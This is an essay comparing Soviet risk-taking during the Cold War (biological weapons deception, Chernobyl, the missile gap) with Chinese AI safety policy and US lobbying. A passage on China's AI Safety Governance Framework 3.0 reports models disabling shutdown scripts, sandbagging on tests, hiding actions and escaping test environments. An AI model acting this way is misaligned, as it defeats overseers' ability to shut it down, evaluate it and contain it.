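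British and American leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as fifteen times to close the Soviet biological weapons programme. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how officials prepared their denials. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected that sharing information would contradict every earlier Soviet statement, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. In August Shevardnadze told the American secretary of state, from prepared notes, "We have no biological weapons."

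The officials also deceived one another. In May 1990 the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Gorbachev a misleadingly selective history of the programme. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before that letter unclear, while Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal and repeatedly denied it existed. Yeltsin promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts, so even a sincere promise from Moscow was weak evidence that the work would stop.

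### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Many Soviet officials believed that the United States had never given up its germ weapons, and Americans had encouraged them to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American weapons programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet programme a few months later.

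Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that, after interviewing former officials and senior scientists, he had concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. In their 2012 book, he and Zilinskas had called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and suggested that it may have reinforced what Moscow already believed. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying that it may have led to the massive expansion of the anthrax programme.

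These statements are compatible if the false belief made one part of the programme bigger without causing the violation itself. The American deception does not appear in the Central Committee papers that researchers have seen, but those date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Stronger evidence is that Moscow started the programme in 1928, when no other country had one, so it had not needed an American example. Soviet intelligence also searched for the supposed American programme for two decades without finding a single site, and the Soviet work continued.

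The belief that the Americans would cheat made it easier for Soviet officials to justify cheating. Officials who expected to cheat readily assumed that the Americans would too, and the treaty had no inspections that could have shown they were wrong. But the record does not show that the Soviet Union would have kept the treaty if it had trusted the United States.

### The flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

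Chernobyl, which some writers now use as a warning about Chinese AI, was an accident that involved no hostile plan or broken treaty. The reactor that exploded there on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry off the heat. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer, so in some conditions more boiling raised the reactor's power, which boiled still more water.

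Operators slowed the reaction by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core. A length of graphite hung below each absorber. When an operator raised a rod all the way, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod pushed the graphite down into that water. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in. According to a Soviet commission's report, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the effect depended on how many rods were already in the core. With the equivalent of 30 rods inserted, an emergency shutdown quickly reduced the reaction. With 15, it had little effect for the first six seconds, and with seven, it accelerated the reaction for the first eight.

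On the night of the accident, the operators were running a test at less than a third of the planned power, with almost all the rods raised. As the test began, the pumps slowed and more of the water turned to steam. The operators then triggered the emergency shutdown, and the power soared. The IAEA's advisers could not be certain what started the surge, but they thought the rods probably contributed decisively.

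Engineers had found the flaw two and a half years before the accident, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief design engineer and the project's scientific manager both knew. The scientific manager warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". The commissions supervising the start-ups proposed redesigning the rods and limiting the number of rods that operators could fully raise until then. The chief design engineer told other plants that changes were coming, but he never made them. According to the IAEA's advisers, specialists widely assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

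The Soviet Union had the technical means to shut the reactors down faster. After the accident, its engineers built an emergency system that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds. The original designers had wanted to avoid sudden shutdowns because RBMK plants supplied a large share of the power on their local grids, and the regulator was too weak to resist the pressure to keep producing. Nobody told the operators that the emergency system could raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it when few rods were in the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor's documentation never mentioned this.

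This partly reflected a tolerance for accidents, since people who had read a clear warning left the reactors running. It also reflected weak safety practice, since nobody had done the analysis that would have shown how likely a disaster was. The designers therefore never had to accept a known high risk, unlike the minister with the faulty railway controller. Nobody had much reason to commission that analysis in a system that penalised lost output.

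Foreign experts underrated the problem even after the Chernobyl explosion. In August 1986 Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the explosion by breaking the rules, and the IAEA's advisers found this plausible. Soviet experts did not acknowledge the flaw in the control rods until 1987, by which time Western analysts had inferred that there was such a flaw. The chairman of a later inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and the institute overseeing the science had refused to give him the recorded data. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame to the design and the regulators and withdrew several accusations against the operators, but still condemned them for changing the test on the spot.

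### Guarded warheads and the Dead Hand

The Soviet Union took much more care with its nuclear warheads. It stored many of them apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, although this changed for intercontinental missiles once they stood ready in silos from the late 1960s. In *False alarms and incidents*, Podvig (2025) finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. According to interviews published by Burr and Savranskaya, standing orders were to destroy nuclear weapons with mines and special devices, rather than fire them, if NATO troops were about to overrun the site.

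American bombers patrolled with live hydrogen bombs in the 1960s so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. In January 1961 one bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, and a government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The air force stopped the flights after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. With these patrols, the United States accepted more risk of an accident than the Soviet Union did. The comparison is incomplete because Moscow disclosed much less about its accidents. Its serious accidents at sea included the loss of the submarine K-219 with its nuclear missiles in 1986.

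The Dead Hand looks like an exception to Soviet caution. Engineers designed the system, known in Russian as Perimeter, in case an American attack cut off the order to retaliate. It would launch command missiles that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Witnesses disagree about whether a person had to start this process or whether sensors that detected light, shock waves and radiation could start it alone.

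General Danilevich told interviewers for the 1995 Pentagon study that the General Staff had explored an automatic trigger, judged it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work on it. Several other witnesses said that the armed forces did deploy one, but would have activated it only in a crisis. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter, also described a system that officials first had to turn on. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* adds that the system included three duty officers in a bunker. None of these accounts describes a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself in peacetime.

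Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning instead of firing before any missiles landed. But if the automatic version existed, the leadership would have switched it on when a false reading was most dangerous.

An accidental explosion in one country could start a war with the other, so each had a reason to help its rival prevent one. In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet side about permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authority. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether Washington has shared such technology with a rival has depended on how complicated the technology is. Officials can explain a simple lock without revealing how a warhead works. More advanced safeguards are part of the warhead's design, so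 helping a rival install them requires long contact between engineers who trust each other not to learn too much. American and Russian weapons laboratories had built such ties by the mid-1990s and worked together on warhead safety. The United States had no such ties with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan a few years later, and did not share the more advanced safeguards with either.

### Secrecy and incentives

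Secrecy is a large part of why Americans overrated Soviet aggression and underrated Soviet cheating. Analysts could see missile silos in satellite images, though many misread their purpose. They could not see what was growing in a fermenter, and a germ weapons factory can look much like a vaccine plant. Even the people operating a Soviet reactor could not see the flaw in its control rods.

Secrecy explains less about the Soviet Union's behavior than incentives do, since the same secretive state guarded its warheads closely and neglected its reactors. A stolen warhead or a disobedient general would have threatened the party leaders themselves, so they put up with guards, storage and delay. The managers of Biopreparat and the reactor institutes stood to lose money and standing if they stopped work, and most of the danger fell on people who did not know about it. Secrecy made this worse by keeping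 warnings from those who could have used them. The operators at Chernobyl, for example, had never learned the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad.

The United States was more open than the Soviet Union, but it was also careless in some areas. Its air force flew live hydrogen bombs over American towns for years because it feared a Soviet surprise attack. The Soviet witnesses later said their country had never intended one.

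## Does the Cold War comparison carry over to AI?

Critics of the AI race narrative often draw on the Cold War. They say American analysts overestimated Soviet recklessness because the Soviet Union was secretive, the analysts assumed the worst, and some of the institutions judging the threat benefited from alarm. They argue that the same causes now affect American judgments of Chinese AI, which therefore probably overstate the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes part of this argument. It compares the technology industry's lobbying over China to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. In their review of writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks report critics' similar objection that the story inflates China's abilities and serves technology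 and defence companies.

All three causes are real, but they did not always make American estimates too pessimistic. Western experts underestimated the Soviet failures that most resemble careless AI development.

### The missile gap

The missile gap of the late 1950s is the clearest case of exaggeration. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it was also pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy said so in his 1960 campaign. US intelligence agencies published their forecasts in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (US Intelligence Board, 1959) and revised them sharply in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

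| Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' forecast, 1959 estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force intelligence, same estimate | 185 | 640 |
| Agencies' revised figures, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force intelligence, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed only two such missiles by the end of 1960, and the United States never had fewer than its rival.

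Secrecy contributed, since the forecast collapsed within months once new evidence let analysts identify the launch sites. Worst-case estimates also contributed. Until January 1960 the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles Moscow could build, and politicians compared that figure with the number Washington planned to build. Institutional interests influenced the forecasts too. In 1960, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet missiles in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The agencies had much the same evidence, so secrecy can't explain why they disagreed in this order. The Air Force stood to get more missiles and bombers if the threat was large, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money and so benefited from a low figure.

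The critics' argument leaves out two other causes. American analysts worked out how many missiles a sensible Soviet planner would want and assumed that Moscow was building them, but Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also bluffed, boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number didn't matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

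The AI argument depends on rivals' recklessness being overestimated, but the missile gap was an error about the size of an arsenal. The agencies judged Soviet recklessness rather well. In their general estimate of Soviet policy for 1960, reprinted in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, they predicted lasting Soviet hostility but no "policies of recklessness". They thought Soviet leaders were convinced that they must avoid a general nuclear war because the consequences would be intolerable, and retired Soviet officers told Hines much the same thirty years later. As in the 1970s, only a minority took the darkest view of Soviet intentions. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the estimate, warning that Moscow might soon force the United States to choose between war and backing down.

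### Which mistakes people remember

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, describes the American response to the missile gap as a "mistaken sprint" to outbuild a rival that was not racing. Its other example is the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The project also produced secrets that Soviet spies could steal.

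The article accepted that some sprints are justified. It said the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. Their belief about that programme turned out to be false, but it was still a good reason to act. The article also dismissed talk of an "AI gap" with China, citing American dominance in chips, research and talent. The United States still leads in chips, but Anthropic estimates that the best Chinese models are now only months behind.

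Two false alarms are not enough to estimate how often such alarms are false. According to the CIA history, the agencies underestimated the number of Soviet missile launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s. Someone who lowered a forecast in 1963 because the missile gap had been a false alarm would have made it less accurate, since the forecast was already far too low.

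False alarms are also easier to remember than missed threats, because they leave behind a public forecast, a catchy name and embarrassed officials. When the agencies missed most of the Soviet germ weapons programme, they had made no frightening prediction to mock, and few people knew of the mistake until defectors described the programme.

If past estimates erred in both directions, it is sensible to widen one's range without moving its middle. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks that Chinese companies release between 60 and 80 percent of their strongest models without serious testing. The Cold War record would be a good reason to widen that range to between 50 and 90 percent, but not to lower it to between 30 and 50 percent.

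### Who promoted the race in Washington

The best evidence that interested parties shape American views of Chinese AI comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation based on a research paper its author wrote with three colleagues. It traces the story to 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

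Companies have cited competition with China when asking for lighter regulation and more military spending on AI. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data. Arbel and Tokson found in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that lobbyists used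 the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, and there is evidence for this. It cites Axios reporters who say that Biden administration officials talked about beating China at least as bluntly in private as in public. Amodei says that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, but he also asks for laws that would slow his own company, which a firm that only wanted an excuse to avoid regulation would not do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if others believe in the race, but a sincere believer would also invest in it.

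The debate can be biased even if everyone in it is sincere, because an industry can hire, fund and publicise the people whose views suit it. But some companies benefit commercially from a less alarmed view of the rivalry. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported research groups that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking on chip controls.

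Most of this lobbying was about how hard China is racing and how close it is to winning, and very little was about whether Chinese engineers test their models. The lobbying is therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims that China is racing to AGI, but a much weaker reason to distrust claims that its developers are careless.

### Missiles, reactors and models

Team B's worst errors were about Soviet aggressive intent and the weapons that would serve it, whereas the claim about Chinese AI is that China tolerates accidents and has weak safety practices. The closest Soviet parallels to that claim are the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the Chernobyl reactor accident, and in both cases respected Western experts at first accepted a false Soviet account. A critic who compares China with these cases instead of Team B's errors may become more pessimistic about China.

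Another difference is that competing companies build China's AI, whereas one government commanded the Soviet missile force. "China" may therefore be too large a unit for a judgment about care. Suppose five companies can each build a dangerous model and each has a 20 percent chance of skipping a vital test. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one skips it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

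An American could overestimate how careless the typical Chinese company is and still be right to expect an accident from one of them. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. The same applies to American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. The Soviet Union was also less different than it seems, because rival design bureaus and factory directors there pushed through missiles that the armed forces had not asked for.

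Secrecy causes less error about AI than it did about missiles. In 1976, Americans could not obtain a Soviet missile and measure its accuracy, but anyone can now download an open-weight Chinese model and test it. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, assesses the risks of current Chinese systems and concludes that they pose "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security".

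Testing has limits too. Asialink's essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* observes that missiles can be counted, but it is far harder to work out everything an algorithm can do. Outsiders also can't tell from a downloaded model what its developer checked before release. Two companies could publish equally dangerous models, one after ignoring a warning from its own testers and the other because it had no testers. Outsiders cannot download the models that Chinese companies keep to themselves or those the armed forces use, so the old problem of secrecy remains for these.

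### Would Chinese leaders fear AI as Soviet leaders feared nuclear war?

Soviet leaders avoided nuclear war because they believed it would ruin their own country. Brezhnev's fright during the 1972 exercise fits that belief. The Soviet example suggests that China will be careful with AI only if Chinese leaders believe something similar about AI.

There is reason to doubt that the comparison carries over. According to Transformer, China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the national plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. Transformer uses these facts to show that Beijing is not racing towards a decisive weapon. But a leader who thinks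 of AI as a kind of electricity has no special reason to fear losing control of it, so the best evidence against the race story also undermines the comparison with Soviet restraint.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers in general, not only those in China, to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. By contrast, people had already seen photographs of Hiroshima by the time of Brezhnev's exercise.

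Even leaders who took the danger seriously might go ahead. Let *p* be the chance that pressing on with an AI system ends in disaster, *D* the loss if it does, and *G* what a leader expects to gain by pressing on, including not falling behind a rival. A leader who weighs only these will hold back when

*pD* > *G*.

For a large nuclear exchange, the probability of disaster, *p*, was close to 1 and the gain, *G*, was close to nothing. With AI, a leader who puts *p* at 5 percent will hold back only if disaster would be more than 20 times as bad as giving up the gain. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Officials in Washington could make that choice as easily as officials in Beijing.

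Fear of nuclear war also restrained the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons much more than from building them. Soviet leaders kept building missiles despite that fear, and Hines thought they would have done so even if the United States had cut back. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) uses this pattern to argue against restraint in general. It recalls that opponents of missile defence had promised that the Soviet Union would stop deploying more missiles if the United States held back. The United States accepted strict limits on missile defence in 1972, and Moscow went on to deploy a new generation of missiles. With AI, much of the danger comes from building and testing the system, as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident showed, so a Chinese leader who feared AI exactly as Brezhnev feared nuclear war might still approve the next training run.

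### Chernobyl as the better comparison

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, both then at CNAS, draw the opposite lesson from the Soviet Union in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). They point out that the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at an obscure power station while the world was worrying about missiles. They think an AI accident is also most likely to come from an authoritarian state, and that the danger is greatest in China.

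Drexel and Kelley attribute this to what they call "disaster amnesia". Chinese censors suppress news of accidents, so the public cannot demand reform and officials escape blame. People remain optimistic about new technology because they seldom hear how it has failed. Local officials also hide accidents from their superiors to protect their careers, which lets small accidents grow. Drexel and Kelley add that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the leader does. Their cases include a rocket that struck a Chinese town in 1996, poisoned infant formula in 2008, the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, whose wreckage was buried, and the first SARS outbreak, which the government covered up for about four months. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley calls China a "hotbed for AI catastrophe" and likens it to the Soviet Union,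 where she thinks similar conditions made a nuclear disaster likely. Drexel and Caleb Withers repeated the warning about China in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024).

Unlike the comparison with Team B, this one is about cutting safety corners, which is the kind of recklessness at issue with AI. It also explains how censorship could cause an accident. That explanation fits Chernobyl, where secrecy kept earlier warnings from the operators.

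*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) names Drexel and Kelley among writers whose talk of an arms race helps to justify dropping established safety standards. The paper is right that Americans developed many of those standards during the nuclear arms race with Moscow. But the charge is unfair to Drexel and Kelley, who urged American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work. CNAS (2025) later applied the Chernobyl warning to Washington, calling reported plans to dismantle the American AI Safety Institute a "self-inflicted wound".

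A more serious weakness is that Drexel and Kelley list disasters without giving rates. Like the critics who cite the missile gap, they chose cases that fit their argument. Commercial aviation is a counterexample. Chinese airlines had a poor safety record in the 1990s. The regulator then tightened its rules, with help from American officials and Boeing, and from August 2010 to March 2022 no airline in mainland China had a fatal passenger crash. Censorship and national ambition persisted throughout. Two years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, investigators had still not published a cause. So Drexel and Kelley are right about the secrecy, but it did not prevent more than a decade of safe flying.

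Airlines have strong reasons to be careful. A crash is hard to hide, foreign regulators can ban a carrier, and powerful people fly. Similar incentives led Soviet leaders to guard their warheads while neglecting their reactors. A Chinese company that sells a model abroad faces some of the same pressures, since foreign customers can see it fail. A system that misbehaves inside a closed laboratory is more like a Soviet reactor, because the failure is easier to hide.

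The claim that the country that is behind takes more risk also has exceptions. In the 1960s the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons but flew patrols with live hydrogen bombs, which the Soviet Union apparently never did. Chinese engineers also don't depend on Chinese newspapers to learn about AI accidents, because American companies have published accounts of some of their own accidents.

Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objections that China regulates AI more than the United States does and that it is behind the United States in AI. They answered that Chinese rules mostly protect the Party's control, and that a follower can copy a foreign model and strip out its safeguards. Their weakest and most dated evidence is Drexel's remark in the 2023 interview that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed "somewhat peripheral". A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported a significant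 shift in how China's AI community discusses the subject.

### Evidence that would favour one comparison

If a Chinese company found a danger in its strongest model and lost significant sales by holding the model back, that would be hard to reconcile with a high tolerance for accidents. A long safety report from a company that never changes a release date would be much weaker evidence of caution, because a careless company could publish one too.

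A serious accident in China would test the idea of disaster amnesia. Drexel and Kelley would expect officials to conceal it and silence the people who reported it. Since Washington and Beijing now have a hotline for AI incidents, Americans could see how long China took to tell them. The absence of reported accidents doesn't support either side of the argument, because it would result from either safety or censorship.

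Comparisons between Chinese and American practice should allow for the gap in capability. A Chinese model released today may be about as capable as an American one from several months ago, so its testing should be compared with the testing that the earlier model received. If Chinese companies test less even at the same level of capability, they may lack the means or be unwilling. Improvement once they have more staff, more computing power and published methods to copy would suggest that they had lacked the means, and continued thin testing would suggest unwillingness.

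Researchers could also measure the bias in American judgments directly. They could ask company lobbyists, intelligence analysts and independent specialists to forecast the same events, such as whether a particular Chinese company will publish safety tests with its next model, and score the answers. If the people who gain from alarm were consistently too pessimistic, officials would know how much to discount their forecasts. This need not take decades or require an open archive, since the Air Force's forecast for 1961 was plainly wrong within about two years.

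## What Chinese officials, scientists and the public say about AI risk

Fear kept Soviet leaders from starting a nuclear war, so the Cold War comparison is reassuring only if Chinese leaders also fear AI. In 2026 they spoke more often than before, and in more authoritative places, about losing control of AI. But their government also wants AI agents in almost every part of Chinese life by 2030 and rejected the American call for a slowdown.

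Official statements are weak evidence of what a government will do, but some are better evidence than others. Pipes trusted what Soviet generals told one another over what Brezhnev told the United Nations. This makes some sense, because a warning in a journal for party officials is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech in Geneva. But Soviet officers also had to tell each other they believed in victory, whether or not they did. The most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interests, such as when an official admits a failure in his own department.

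### From a future danger to a present one

China's fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version each September since 2024. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the Chinese internet. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters of the first version could not rule out a future AI that would gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treated the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and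 policy advisers understand AI risk. They saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, alongside the Party's usual concern about what people can read.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, describes some of these dangers as already present. Its preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will outrun human foresight and control. A boxed passage lists incidents that the industry has reported. Some models ignored an order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment into real computer systems.

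American safety researchers worry about the same incidents, none of which involves politically sensitive text. China's internet regulator oversees the document, so Drexel's 2023 remark that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral no longer fits.

TC260 also acknowledges that users can remove or bypass the safeguards in open-weight models, which Chinese companies are known for, and that developers cannot repair every copy. This admission is awkward for an industry whose success the state press celebrates, so it is better evidence of real concern than a general statement about humanity. TC260 balances it by criticizing closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell, because outsiders can't audit their safeguards.

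The Framework's principles make promoting AI innovation "the first priority" and promise developers room for trial and error in regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision. They also call for timely action against threats to human survival and for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

### What the law requires

The Framework is guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow, according to Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. He said in a state television interview, reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Ignoring it could therefore count against a company with its regulator.

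Most of China's binding AI rules concern what AI services show the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees content rules, algorithm registration, security assessments and labels on synthetic media, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an article for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group. Lee writes that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking these rules, especially over political content, than about what a future model might be able to do, because a violation can damage their business now.

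Some newer measures come closer to addressing loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

China's Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability for harm caused by AI, which *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* explains (Yablonskaya, 2026). For software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care when their systems are more autonomous. Robots and other physical systems are held to a stricter standard. Such liability gives companies a financial reason to test their models. It does less to prevent the worst accidents,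 because no company could pay for them and a court can act only afterwards.

China has so far preferred to add passages on AI to existing laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law, for example, creates no new binding duties for AI developers, and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, reads it mainly as a signal of the government's priorities. That may be changing. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that by December officials had announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI. If the law covers training and internal testing, it will apply when a model could first escape its developer, whereas content rules mostly apply later, when the public starts using the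 model.

Chinese officials have been fairly frank about gaps in AI safety testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak model guardrails. A colleague at a state research institute described the intended system, in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would check the results and regulators would make spot checks.

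Wang's complaint is good evidence that safety practice is weak, and it suggests that a lack of resources is part of the cause. A government that only wanted to look responsible would be unlikely to announce that its tests of guardrails were inadequate, although an agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to talk about gaps.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese usually uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety from accidents and security against enemies. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that resists being switched off, a stolen database, a foreign cyberattack or a false rumour about a party leader. TC260's list of risks includes export controls by "individual countries", plainly a reference to American restrictions on chips. An American who reads "AI safety" in every translation will overestimate Beijing's worry about accidents, while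 one who always reads "security" may miss that worry altogether.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's civilian intelligence service, uses the word mostly in the second sense. In September he published an essay on AI in a journal affiliated with the CAC. According to Lee, he named six categories of risk and put political security first. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He also wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, none of which would slow development.

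The minister is responsible for catching spies and dissidents, so he naturally begins with them. His essay shows what the powerful security services want from AI policy, but it is weaker evidence about what Xi Jinping or the Framework's drafters fear most.

### Does Beijing weigh control against speed?

Lee argues that Americans debate safety and speed, meaning how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. The Party fears that AI will weaken its command over information and social order, but it also wants the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. The government's "AI+" plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee places the security ministry and the CAC on the side of control, and the industry ministry and the National Development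 and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, on the side of speed. Scientists and officials who study frontier risks form a third, smaller group with much less power.

Her account explains the binding rules well, since they deal mainly with content. It also fits Lohn's view that China is racing more to adopt AI than to build the most capable system. But even if China never reaches the frontier, widespread adoption makes accidents with agents more dangerous, because more people and machines would depend on those agents.

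Lee's account is less useful as a guide to what officials worry about. Party documents discuss models that disable a shutdown script, which they would have little reason to do if the Party cared only about controlling information. Lee places the industry ministry in the camp that favours speed, but a think tank under the ministry listed "alignment resistance" among the frontier risks in a report summarised by AI Safety in China. The term refers to models resisting their makers' attempts to shape their aims. Wang Ruomeng of the economic planning commission has said that no single company, industry or country can handle AI safety alone. Lee acknowledges that the two camps overlap and that Chinese policy recognises loss of control as a risk.

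In July Xi attended China's biggest AI conference, in Shanghai, for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Lee also asks whose control this slogan refers to. A party could keep machines obedient to humans while using them to keep other people obedient to itself. People abroad would then have less reason to fear a Chinese AI accident, but just as much reason to fear Chinese power.

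In November, after Lee's article appeared, the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, used stronger language, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects reactions to it. Matt Sheehan, one of the analysts of the 2025 Framework, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others took it as the journal's own view and saw no change of policy.

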